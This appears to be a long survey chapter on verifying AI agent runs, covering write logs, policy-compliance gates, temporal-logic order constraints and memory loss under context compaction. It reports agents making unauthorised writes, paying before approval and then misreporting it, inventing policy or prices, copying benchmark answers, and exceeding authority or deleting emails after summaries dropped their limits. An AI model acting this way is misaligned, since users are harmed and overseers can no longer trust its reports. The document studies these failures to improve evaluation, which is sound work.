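The final database doesn't show that the agent deleted the guest list and then restored it. Some harm can also remain after the agent reverses an action. For example, if the agent shares the list with the wrong caterer for an hour and then withdraws access, the caterer may have kept a copy.

A required state can also disappear before the task ends. Suppose the user asks the agent to keep a provisional hold on a second hall until the first one confirms, and then release it. No hold should remain at the end, so an agent that never placed one leaves the same records as an agent that did what the user asked.

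A verifier can log and check every write, meaning every action that changes a record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task specifies a goal and the writes the user has authorised. Apart from a few writes needed for bookkeeping, the grader counts any unauthorised write as collateral damage, even if a later write reverses it.

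Eleven models met the goal in 89% of 2,211 runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included an unauthorised write. In one typical case, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, two messages match, and the agent picks one without asking. Such ambiguous tasks inflate the 12.8% because they have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The models differed far more in how often they made unauthorised writes than in how often they met the goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met about 88% of goals, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

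With a log of writes, the grader can also rebuild any earlier state by starting from s0 and replaying the writes up to that point. Chen describes two ways this can go wrong. Some tools return different results at different times, so the replay may diverge from the original run. Other tools save a change and then report an error, and a replay that mishandles such errors can produce a state the agent never reached.

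*Snapshots*, copies of the records that the harness saves at chosen moments, avoid these problems but take up storage. In the meeting run, the harness could save one just before each payment so that the grader could check whether finance had already approved that payment. Snapshots also let developers grade old runs again after they fix a test. Terminal-Bench 3.0, for example, saves files such as database snapshots at the end of each trial and grades them in a separate container, a sealed-off computing environment. The separation also blocks many ways for an agent to tamper with the grading.

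Developers can also list events that must happen during a run and events that must not. ToolSandbox, a benchmark that Apple researchers released in 2024, calls them *milestones* and *minefields*. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer records, similarly checks that the agent took the required actions with the right inputs and in the right order, and used no forbidden tool. Other actions may come between the required ones. For the meeting run, the milestones could be a written confirmation that the hall seats 40, then the approval, then the payment. A minefield would be sending invitations before the hall is booked.

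Microsoft warns against prescribing too much of the agent's path. An agent handling the quiet-room request might read the ticket before the booking, skip an unnecessary lookup or retry after a temporary error, and a test that accepted only one exact sequence of tool calls would reject all three. A list of events is more useful when it includes only those that matter to the user or that a rule requires. The next section covers rules that an agent can break while leaving correct records.

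Damage that remains at the end may still be reversible. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) plants marked records, called canaries, and compares the database before and after each trial. It then tries to recover any lost canaries with the database's own tools and counts a loss as permanent only if recovery fails. The study records the initial damage separately, since a company may have to work without the data until someone restores it.

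### Where state checks fail

Some tasks have several acceptable outcomes. Dozens of halls might suit the meeting, and a grader that accepts only one of them would fail an agent that booked another. ThinkingBox excludes such tasks, so its scores don't cover work where the agent must choose between acceptable outcomes. Assertions handle these tasks better, because a grader could require exactly one new booking, for a hall that seats at least 40 and costs no more than a set amount, and use a closed-world rule to reject everything else. But if the developer forgets a condition, such as wheelchair access, the grader will accept a hall that doesn't meet it.

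A check also covers only the tables and fields it reads. *CRM-Agent-Bench* tested this by adding a $1 transfer between two customers' accounts after a valid purchase. The grader accepted the run because none of its checks covered those balances. It also accepted a sequence that created three $55 records but only one receipt, because it didn't count transactions.

The database study tests its own check in a similar way. Before the trials, its developers deliberately damaged each type of database and confirmed that the comparison detected the damage. They compare permissions, settings and expiry times as well as the data. If an agent shortens an expiry time, every record may still be in place when the agent stops, but the database will delete them later.

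Some qualities of an agent's work aren't recorded in any database field. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to recommend a restaurant for a group dinner, using a folder of messages and other files. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant and would have passed a check of the name alone, but only 152 met every requirement. Another 331 failed only because the recommendation didn't name the files that supported the group's budget or timing, so the user couldn't easily check it.

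## Checking the agent's actions and statements against rules and observations

Suppose the $12,000 hall in the meeting run requires a $9,000 deposit. The agent pays it at step 80, gets finance's approval at step 85, and tells the user, "Finance approved the deposit before I paid it." The final records still pass the state check, but the agent broke the approval rule and then misinformed the user, so the run is a corrupt success. The false successes that Advani counted are a separate group, because those runs failed the state check.

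The software an agent uses often doesn't stop it from breaking rules. According to *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), some tools in τ-bench carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbids the change. The agent therefore complies only if it applies the relevant rules itself before every change. To find out whether it did, a verifier has to compare the agent's actions and messages with the rules and with the information the agent had retrieved.

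### Four comparisons

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) presents a method for checking an agent's actions and statements called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It divides the agent's actions into reading (retrieving information), writing (changing a record) and communicating (sending the user a message). An ordinary log of tool calls covers only reading and writing. A verifier that also has the messages and the written policy can make four comparisons.

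Let R_t, W_t and C_t be what the agent reads, writes and communicates at step t. Let P be the policy, and let O_≤t be everything the tools have returned by step t. Each check gives 1 if its condition holds at every step and 0 otherwise. The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", and ↔ means "matches in both directions".

| Check | Condition at every step t | A breach in the meeting run |
|---|---|---|
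| Policy compliance, I_pc | the agent's actions satisfy P | The agent pays the $9,000 deposit before finance approves it |
| Policy faithfulness, I_pf | claims about policy in C_t ⊆ P | The agent tells the user that deposits don't need approval |
| Execution consistency, I_ec | claims about actions in C_t ↔ (R_t, W_t) | The agent reports that it sent the invitations, but it never did |
| Data faithfulness, I_df | data in C_t ⊆ O_≤t | The agent reports a $6,000 deposit, but the invoice lists $9,000 |

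An agent can satisfy either policy compliance or policy faithfulness without satisfying the other. It may describe the approval rule correctly and then ignore it, or get the rule wrong and still happen to act within it. Execution consistency covers omissions as well as false claims, so an agent also fails if it makes a change without telling the user.

A statement can pass the data faithfulness check even if it relies on information that has since been corrected. For example, an agent might read on a venue's website at step 20 that the hall holds 50, and the venue might correct the figure to 35 at step 60. If the agent tells the user at step 70 that the hall holds 50, the check still gives 1, because the figure from step 20 is in O_≤t.

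### The gated score

Cao and colleagues combine these checks with the benchmark's own verdict, U, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. They add two checks on how the agent treated the user. I_intent is 1 if the agent respected the user's stated wishes, and I_qf is 1 if it answered every direct question or explained why it didn't. The gated score is the product

U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

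Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation sets the score to 0. In the run with the deposit, U is 1 but I_pc is 0, so U′ is 0. In this method, a corrupt success is any run where U is 1 and U′ is 0.

Cao and colleagues also recorded tone, privacy, cost and redundant tool calls, but left them out of the product. All three models they tested scored perfectly on tone and privacy, and an agent that makes a few redundant tool calls hasn't necessarily broken a rule.

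### How many passes were corrupt

The experiments tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with four trials of each task. GPT-4.1 played the customer. GPT-5 was also the judge for checks that required interpretation. It received the policy, the task's reference solution and the full transcript, and had to identify the turn where each violation occurred.

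| Model and domain | Passed | Passed without a violation | Share of passes that were corrupt | pass^4 | Gated pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

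Between 27% and 78% of passes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Mistral passed more retail runs than Kimi, but the gate reversed their ranking because Kimi had more passes without a violation.

GPT-5 could complete most retail tasks within the rules, but a company couldn't count on it to do so every time. On 87% of the tasks, at least one of its four attempts was a clean pass. All four were clean on only 24%, which is why its gated pass^4 was low.

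### A review of 131 airline runs

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes. In one, a customer with a delayed flight falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which listed her membership as "regular". It then passed her to a human colleague with a summary that described her as a Gold member. The run passed because GPT-5 had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. But the colleague might have relied on the summary and given her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

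In another run, Mistral told a customer that an upgrade would cost an extra $69. He agreed, and Mistral made a change that charged him $209. The final booking matched the expected one, so the run passed. Kimi told a third customer that a flight left at 5 p.m. when the tool had returned 11 p.m. The booking was correct, but the customer would have arrived at the airport six hours early.

GPT-5's most common violation was an action or decision that the policy didn't allow, such as an unauthorised offer of compensation. Kimi mostly misstated the policy, for example by inventing a 48-hour period for free cancellation. Mistral most often invented or miscalculated data, including the number and price of a flight it had never searched for.

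The review confirmed 124 of the 131 cases, with a precision of 94% to 95% for each model. In one of the seven false alarms, the judge marked a correct transfer to a human as a violation. Removing all seven would slightly lower the share of airline passes that were corrupt, from 27%, 38% and 78% to about 25%, 35% and 75%.

Some cases also revealed faults in the benchmark. In one, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy didn't allow it to cancel. GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel the ticket, change the flight or add insurance. It then offered her a new booking on another date, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted, but her message also included the marker that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 never got a turn to make the booking.

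The run passed because the database hadn't changed. If GPT-5 had made the booking, the run would have failed. The task's written criteria prohibited only changes to the old reservation, but the database comparison rejected any change. The case still counted as a corrupt success, partly because GPT-5 had earlier transferred the customer to a human after she explicitly refused a transfer.

Developers can look for such faults by reviewing the simulated user as well as the agent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts τ²-bench to Southeast Asian languages, uses a language model to label the simulated user's mistakes. The labels distinguish mistakes that wrongly helped the agent succeed from those that made its task harder or impossible.

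### How well the figures hold up

Cao and colleagues read only the passes the judge had flagged, so their review measured precision (the share of flags that were correct) but not how many violations the judge had missed. The true violation rates could therefore be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs and had the lowest rate, so the comparison favours it if it tends to overlook its own kinds of mistakes. A second judge from another developer and a human review of some unflagged passes would help address both problems.

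The full review also covered only the airline tasks, while the change in ranking and the largest drops in pass^4 came from retail. The check on the retail results is weaker. Cao and colleagues confirmed 89% of a random sample of 150 error reports by hand, and comparing the agents' actions with the expected ones confirmed about 90% of two other types of report. If 10% of the retail runs marked as corrupt were actually clean, Kimi would still rank above Mistral, with its rate of clean passes rising from 27% to about 30% and Mistral's from 16% to about 21%.

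The gate also treats every violation alike. An agent that leaves a minor question unanswered gets the same zero as one that charges a customer three times the agreed price. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. The judge's mistakes also accumulate when a gate has many factors. If each of the six checks wrongly failed 2% of clean runs, independently of the others, the gate would reject about 11% of them.

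The rate depends heavily on which violations a verifier counts. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, where a program checks every write, the rate on unambiguous tasks was only 4.1%. That benchmark does not count false statements to the user, which were among the most common violations in Cao and colleagues' review. It also used different tasks and models. The range of 27% to 78% therefore applies to three models from 2025 in simulated customer service, under a broad definition of a violation. Newer models may well do better.

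A program can also do some of the checks on statements. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) had agents find functions and classes in public code repositories, and tested whether every file path, number and identifier in an agent's answer had appeared in a tool result. Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly with the default prompt, but almost none of its correct answers passed this test. It seems to have recalled much of the code from training. Such an agent could give an outdated answer if the code has changed since.

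The test automatically passes an agent that refuses to answer, because its reply contains nothing to check. It can also pass an unsupported claim, because an identifier may appear in a tool result that doesn't support what the agent says about it. A language-model judge that read the same runs accepted 6.4% of the answers as supported, while the program accepted 20.9%.

### What the logs of other benchmarks revealed

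*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) shows what else developers can find by reading logs. The researchers ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs. They then used Docent, a tool that searches logs with a language model, on four of the benchmarks, which covered web research, scientific programming, the reproduction of published results and τ-bench's airline tasks.

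Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, instead of working on the task. An outcome grader gives full marks to an agent that copies the correct answer from there. Other agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. A database comparison would normally fail such a booking, but it would give the same zero to an agent that booked nothing. Someone deciding whether to let an agent handle payments needs to know whether it used the wrong card or made no booking.

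The logs also showed one reason some agents scored too low. The instructions for AssistantBench, a test of web research, include not guessing. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, then declined to answer even when they had found the correct information, because they weren't sure it was sufficient. Judging by the final score alone, they would seem to have failed to find it.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that one of the agent programs for τ-bench gave the model worked examples that included tasks from the test. They discovered this by analyzing the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they excluded the results. Checking whether the agents followed airline policy wouldn't have revealed the leak, since an agent can obey every rule while copying a solution.

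### Unwritten rules and missing facts

Checking policy compliance and policy faithfulness requires a written policy. Without one, Cao and colleagues' gate has four checks instead of six. The gate also doesn't cover unwritten professional norms, such as not booking a hall beside a building site for a two-day meeting.

A verifier can take some of the missing rules from the agent's own instructions. AgentPex, the system in *Willful Disobedience* (2026), extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks each run against them, so no one has to write the checks. It checks runs that appear successful as well as those that failed.

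Written rules still need interpretation. *NOMOS* (2026) converts policies into programs that block forbidden tool calls, and one clause in the retail policy requires the customer's confirmation. Blocking significantly increased the share of tasks that the agents completed within the rules if the clause is read as requiring a separate confirmation for each action, but the same runs showed no such gain if one confirmation can cover a batch of actions. Similarly, if the agent in the meeting run splits the $9,000 deposit into two payments of $4,500, a verifier needs to know whether the $5,000 limit applies to each transfer or to the whole deposit.

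Even a clear rule may depend on facts that don't appear in the transcript. Suppose the company prohibits sharing guest lists with suppliers under investigation, and the caterer's status is in a legal database that the agent never opened. Neither the agent nor a verifier that reads only the transcript can tell that sending the list breaks the rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) addresses this by giving the verifier a map of a company's people, documents and permissions. The verifier simulates each action on the map and checks whether the result would break a rule. This method reached 93% accuracy on the paper's test cases, but a company would have to keep the map complete and up to date.

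### Constraints on order instead of a list of steps

Many rules concern what must happen before an action. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), about two thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy are procedural, such as obtaining consent, looking up a record first or doing things in a certain order.

A verifier could compare the run with a reference list of steps, such as searching for venues, getting a quote, asking finance for approval and paying. As with the quiet-room request, requiring an exact match would fail acceptable runs, such as one where the agent asks finance to approve up to $9,000 before it gets the quote.

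A looser comparison, which allows other actions between the listed steps, can instead pass a run that should fail. Suppose the agent pays the deposit at step 80, gets finance's approval for it at step 85, and pays the caterer $3,000 at step 90. The run passes because it contains a quote, an approval and a payment in the right order, and the early payment at step 80 counts as an allowed extra action.

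The verifier should instead check the rule itself: for every payment over $5,000, finance must have approved that payment earlier in the run. This check catches the early deposit and lets the agent do everything else in any order.

Researchers who study business processes have long used constraints of this kind. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes Declare, a language by Pesic and van der Aalst. Declare models are "open", meaning that they allow any sequence of steps that satisfies their constraints, whereas conventional "closed" process models forbid any step they don't list.

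Two of Declare's standard constraints are easy to confuse. *Precedence* means that B may happen only after A has happened, while *response* means that whenever A happens, B must happen later. The booking process in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses both. A customer can get a ticket only after paying, and every payment must eventually be followed by a ticket.

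The approval rule is a precedence constraint. For a single payment, temporal logic expresses it as

(¬pay U approve) ∨ G ¬pay

Here ¬ means "not", U "until", ∨ "or" and G "always". The agent must not pay until finance has approved, and if finance never approves, the agent must never pay.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates formulas like this into small state machines. The machine for the approval rule starts in the state "unapproved". An approval moves it to "approved", where a payment is allowed. A payment in the "unapproved" state moves it to "broken", which it cannot leave. In the run with the deposit, the machine reaches "broken" at step 80 and stays there when the approval arrives at step 85. A developer can run the same machine on a finished log or use it to block the payment before it happens.

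In this simple version, the machine accepts every payment after finance has approved one, so an approval for the catering would also cover the deposit. The verifier has to track each payment separately and match its payee and amount to an approval. Elkoussy and Perez's language allows this because its rules can apply to every item of a given kind in the run.

They also tested how often agents call tools in a required order. On artificial tasks with arithmetic tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a much better compliance score, 0.87 out of 1, but answered only 43% correctly. Following a procedure therefore doesn't guarantee a correct result.

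However, the 15% may overstate the problem, because Elkoussy and Perez generated the order checks from a single reference run for each task, and models sometimes made several calls at once where that run made them one at a time. If the order of two calls makes no difference to the user, a check that requires a particular order can reject an acceptable run, just as a fixed list of steps can. An expert has to decide which parts of the order matter, and Elkoussy and Perez note that writing such constraints takes expert time.

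An open model also allows any harmful action that the developer forgot to forbid. A verifier can reduce this risk by combining constraints on order with a closed list of permitted writes, like the one in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. That list also limits which fields the agent may edit and whether it may notify anyone. For example, an agent with permission to move one meeting in a weekly series may not cancel the whole series.

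Rules can also separate the agent's failures from those of its environment. Xiao and colleagues call their rules contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must meet if the assumption holds. For the airline tasks, a contract could require the agent to make a booking once the customer confirms it, assuming the conversation continues. When the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message as the confirmation, this assumption failed, so the verifier wouldn't count the missing booking as GPT-5's failure.

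## Checking whether earlier facts were kept and used

To follow a rule or request, an agent must still have it when it applies. In the meeting run, the user mentions at step 5 that two guests use wheelchairs. The agent may not need this fact until it looks for another hall, after Venue A's message at step 60. By then the harness may have shortened the conversation, and the agent may have read hundreds of unrelated pages.

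### Following one fact through the run

Harnesses shorten a long history by *compaction*, which usually means replacing the older text with a summary the model writes. An agent may also save notes to a memory file and search them later. The fact about the wheelchairs can therefore be lost at several points, and a loss at each point leaves different evidence.

| Stage | What a verifier can read | A failure in the meeting run |
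|---|---|---|
| Observation | The messages and tool results that reached the model | The harness never passes on the user's message |
| Recording | The memory file after each write | The agent saves "40 guests, $30,000" and leaves out the wheelchairs |
| Retention | Each summary, and later versions of the memory file | The summary at step 50 omits the wheelchairs |
| Retrieval | The agent's memory searches and their results | The note exists, but a search for "venue budget" doesn't return it |
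| Use | The agent's searches, its questions to venues and its choice | The note is in the context, and the agent books a hall up a flight of stairs |

To tell whether the agent failed to retrieve a fact or failed to use it, a verifier needs the exact text the model received when it chose the hall. If the wheelchairs appear in the memory file but not in that text, retrieval failed. If they appear in the text, the agent had the fact and didn't apply it. The verifier can't tell which happened from a transcript of the whole conversation, because the transcript still contains messages that compaction removed from the agent's context.

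### Meeting the requirement by luck

Suppose the summary at step 50 omits the wheelchairs. At step 65 the agent searches for a new hall, considers only price and capacity, and books the cheapest one that seats 40. The hall happens to be on the ground floor with a level entrance. A state check passes the run even if it tests for wheelchair access.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent forgets the accessibility requirement in half of its runs, and that 60% of the halls it might then choose are accessible. Out of 100 runs, the 50 in which it remembers all pass, and so do 30 of the 50 in which it forgets. The pass rate is 80%, but in 30 of those 80 passes the agent chose an accessible hall by luck.

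In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterward it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had kept the instruction in only 25 sessions, and 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions were among the 75 that had lost it. A grader that checked only the inbox would have passed the 70 sessions without deletions, even though the agent had lost the instruction in 47 of them.

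The same paper proposes a correction for luck, called *effective retention*. Let c_never be the rate at which agents comply when nobody has given them the instruction, c_after the rate when they received it before compaction, and c_reminded the rate when the instruction appears again right after the summary. Then

effective retention = (c_after − c_never) / (c_reminded − c_never)

Suppose agents book accessible halls 60% of the time when they were never told about the wheelchairs, 98% when reminded, and 70% after compaction. A reminder adds 38 points to the baseline, and agents after compaction keep only 10 of them. Effective retention is therefore 26%, much lower than the raw rate of 70%.

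This measure describes an agent over many runs. To tell whether one pass was lucky, a verifier can check whether the agent asked any venue about access or rejected a hall because of its stairs. Developers can also make luck less likely by designing the task so that the cheapest hall has stairs.

### Asking the agent for the fact

The oldest way to test memory is to give a system a long history and then ask about it. For *LongMemEval*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote 500 questions for chat assistants and hid the evidence for each in a series of conversations. The evidence is often an aside, such as a user mentioning a new car while asking about insurance. The questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several conversations, reasoning about time, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

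In the shorter version, the history is about 115,000 tokens long. GPT-4o answered 87% of the questions correctly when given only the conversations that contained the evidence, and 61% when given the whole history. These results are from 2024 and current models would score higher, but the comparison is still useful because it separates finding a fact from reasoning about it.

Wu and colleagues also examined where memory failed in two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of a smaller set of questions correctly and Coze answered 33%. Coze mostly failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly. ChatGPT usually recorded them, but later altered them when it compressed its notes. The wrong answers looked similar, so only the stored memories could show whether a fact had never been recorded or had been altered later.

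With the researchers' own memory system, 40% to 50% of the wrong answers came after the search had returned the right evidence. About a tenth of the correct answers came when the search had missed some of the evidence. In most of these cases, the question concerned a fact that had changed, and the search had found the new version, which was enough to answer correctly, but not the old one. The strict scoring counted this as a failed search.

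Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, tested memory in a way closer to how agents receive information. Their benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, gives a system between 103,000 and 1.44 million tokens in pieces, tells it to memorise each piece, and then asks 2,071 questions. It tests retrieving details, learning new tasks from examples, understanding a long text as a whole, and replacing outdated facts.

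No design was best at everything. GPT-4o-mini scored 60.5% on retrieving details when it used a simple keyword search over the stored text, and 49.2% when it read as much of the text as fitted in its context. On understanding long texts, direct reading did better, scoring 46.2% against 35.6% for the search. A search suits a single fact such as the wheelchairs, but the fragments it returns are less useful when the answer depends on the whole history. GPT-5-mini had the best overall score, 60.6%, without a separate memory system.

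Both benchmarks use conversations, novels and collections of facts. *AMA-Bench* (2026) instead asks about the records of working agents, including their actions and tool results. The paper's memory system answered 57.2% of the questions correctly, 11 points more than the strongest existing system. Many systems search for notes worded like the question, which tends to lose the links between causes and effects. For example, the note "cancelled the first hall" may not resemble a question about why the catering address changed.

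A direct question also reminds the agent to look for the answer, so even a high score doesn't show that the agent would use the fact unprompted. For example, nobody asks "Do any of the guests use wheelchairs?" while the agent is comparing halls. Questioning a running agent may also change what it does next, so it is safer for the verifier to copy the run at that step, question the copy and let the original continue.

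### Watching whether later actions respect the fact

A second kind of test gives the agent a fact early on, then a task it can't do properly without that fact. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) checks whether agents carry constraints from earlier interactions into their tool calls. In the meeting run, a test like this would check whether the agent asked for step-free access when it searched for venues.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to longer work. The benchmark has 701 tasks, each divided into sessions that depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent may buy a television and a soundbar in separate sessions, then have to choose a wall mount that suits both. Other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web, and working through mathematics and physics. On average, a task has 6.9 dependent parts and takes 57 steps.

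He and colleagues found that systems with nearly perfect scores on older memory tests did poorly. The best combination in their main experiment completed 20% of tasks, averaged over the subject areas. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they tested later with the full history in its context, satisfied 89% of the individual constraints in the travel tasks but didn't complete a single trip correctly. Newer models may do better, but remembering most of the requirements isn't enough when a plan has to meet all of them.

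Two of their cases show how the text in an agent's context reveals whether the agent lacked a fact it needed or had the fact and didn't use it. In the first, an agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the instructions said that compact soundbars don't go with low-profile mounts. The agent's memory search returned the compatibility rules but not the earlier purchase, so it bought a low-profile mount. In the second, an agent had to book a breakfast that cost within 10% of another traveller's $48 lunch. The lunch price was in its context, among 20,000 characters of history, but the agent chose a $19 restaurant.

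To estimate the benefit of better memory, He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of the earlier sessions and short notes on how to do the work. Success rose from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel, from 6% to 11% in web search and from 26% to 42% in mathematics, so most failures remained. In another test on the travel tasks, all earlier information stayed in the context. Agents satisfied 48% of constraints that didn't depend on earlier ones, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four.

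These results suggest that agents often fail to use information they already have, but don't prove that memory is the cause, because planning a trip for nine people is hard even with every fact available. *MemGym* (2026) compares nine earlier benchmarks and lists none of them as isolating memory from other skills. A developer can separate memory failures from other failures by giving the same agent the same sub-task on its own, with every relevant fact in the request. If the agent then succeeds, the original failure probably came from memory or the length of the context.

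### What compaction removes

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) treats a single compaction as a message of limited length, from which the agent must later answer a question. By a simple counting argument, a summary of b bits can't preserve the answers to more than b independent yes-or-no questions, so whoever writes it has to guess which questions will come up. At step 50 the agent has already chosen Venue A, so the guests' wheelchairs may seem to be no longer relevant.

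Standing instructions are especially likely to be lost when an agent's history is shortened. *Lost in Context Compaction* inserted 15 different instructions into histories of about 100,000 tokens and used another model to check whether each shortened version still contained them. The shortened versions, which included summaries, kept 17% of the instructions on average, though most of the models that wrote them were small. On longer histories, GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98%, depending on the kind of conversation. Repeating an instruction or saying that it was important helped somewhat.

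In one set of agent records, summaries of 10,000-token histories kept about 90% of the instructions, but that share fell substantially as the histories grew longer. The summaries most often dropped instructions about how to work, such as checking something before answering.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on realistic programming tasks. In ProgramBench, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its behaviour and documentation. The first message states three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, an average of 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Because later summaries build on earlier ones, a dropped rule rarely comes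 back.

Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Yet the task scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made compaction more frequent, so grading only the outcome would have revealed almost nothing about the missing rules. The agents could recover their progress by reading their own files, but the rules existed only in the conversation.

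Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Of 269 constraints that users stated, the next summary kept 81%. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. In the meeting run, a summary is therefore more likely to keep "book a hall for 40" than "don't contact the guests directly".

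A missing rule doesn't necessarily lead to a violation. In the ProgramBench runs where agents cheated, they started before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why they began. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tests the effect more directly by varying what the summary contains. The agent never overstepped the limits on its authority when summaries included them, but it did so in 87% of runs when summaries left them out. In one example, the summary kept the goal of restoring a service and the fact that an older version was available, but omitted the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

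One remedy is to store instructions separately. In the compaction study, Wang and her co-authors had a small model read each user message and copy any standing instruction to a list, which the harness then added to the summary.

This kept more than 90% of the instructions, and compliance on two-option test questions rose from about 54%, close to guessing, to between 93% and 96%. A verifier can also use the list as requirements to check the run against.

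Compaction can also change how an agent treats a fact it still has. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a coding session in which an agent had found a way to do exactly what the user wanted. The harness compacted the history before the agent built anything. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

They restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. Without compaction, the agent kept to its decision in all 15 runs. Their own compaction method keeps all user messages and the agent's visible text word for word. With it, the agent kept to its decision about twice as often as with two alternative methods. Asking the agent about the files or the user's request could miss this failure, because the agent may remember both but forget that it had already made the decision. Restarting from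 a saved point shows what the agent would have done with its full history. The study covers only one decision, so its rates may not apply to other tasks.

### Agents that write down what they believe

A summary mixes past events, conclusions and plans, which makes it hard to check. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memory*, present Progression of States, a framework in which the agent keeps a structured record of what it currently believes. At step t the record is

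B_t = (W_t, G, Δ_t^E, Δ_t^A)

W_t describes the relevant part of the world as entities, their states and the relations between them. Each state and relation has a source, a level of confidence and, where available, supporting evidence. G is the goal. Δ_t^E lists what the agent still needs to find out, and Δ_t^A lists what it still needs to achieve.

In the meeting run, W_t could list the guests as an entity, with "two use wheelchairs" as their state and the user's message at step 5 as the source. The question "Does the new hall have a lift?" would go in Δ_t^E, and the task "book an accessible hall" would go in Δ_t^A.

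After each action, the agent drafts an update. A second component, the Belief Sentinel, looks for contradictions, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, within the draft and between the draft and the evidence. The agent revises the draft before choosing its next action. The framework also detects when the agent keeps acting without resolving anything on its lists, and steers it towards a different kind of action.

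Luo and colleagues tested the framework with three models on four benchmarks, and it had the best overall result in every case. With Qwen3.7-Plus, it succeeded on 89% of simulated household tasks, compared with 72% for the strongest alternative. Without the consistency check, its success rate was 74%. With GLM-5.3, a stronger model on these tasks, the gain was only from 96% to 97%. Keeping the record also uses many tokens. On a benchmark of software failures, the full system used about five times as many as an agent that read its whole history.

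The main advantage for a verifier is that it can compare successive records. If the wheelchairs are in the record at step 49 but not at step 51, the verifier knows the agent lost that fact between those steps. It can also catch an agent that removes the question "Does the new hall have a lift?" from the list without asking anyone. Because the agent chooses its actions based on this record instead of the full history, a fact missing from the record probably didn't influence the choice.

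The record can still be wrong. The same model writes the beliefs and runs the Sentinel, so it may make the same mistake in both roles. The agent also decides how to respond to the Sentinel's objections. The experiments measured task success, which is only indirect evidence that individual entries were accurate. A verifier should therefore trace important entries back to the original messages and tool results.

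Even an accurate entry doesn't show that the agent acted on it. In the inbox experiment, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction not to delete anything in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A developer can test whether the wheelchair note affected the choice of hall by restarting the meeting run just before step 65, several times with the note and several times without it. If the agent books accessible halls equally often in both cases, the note made no measurable difference.

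## Checking whether contrary evidence changed the agent's conclusion

In the meeting run, Venue A's capacity is originally 50, but a message from the venue at step 60 lowers it to 35. An agent that perfectly remembers the original figure will still book a hall that is too small unless that message changes its conclusion.

A verifier has to establish three things. First, the agent must have seen the evidence, meaning that the venue's message was in the text the model received. Second, the evidence must have been relevant to something the agent believed or planned at the time, so a message about the venue's other hall would not count. Third, the agent must then have changed that belief or plan, or given a reason for discounting the evidence.

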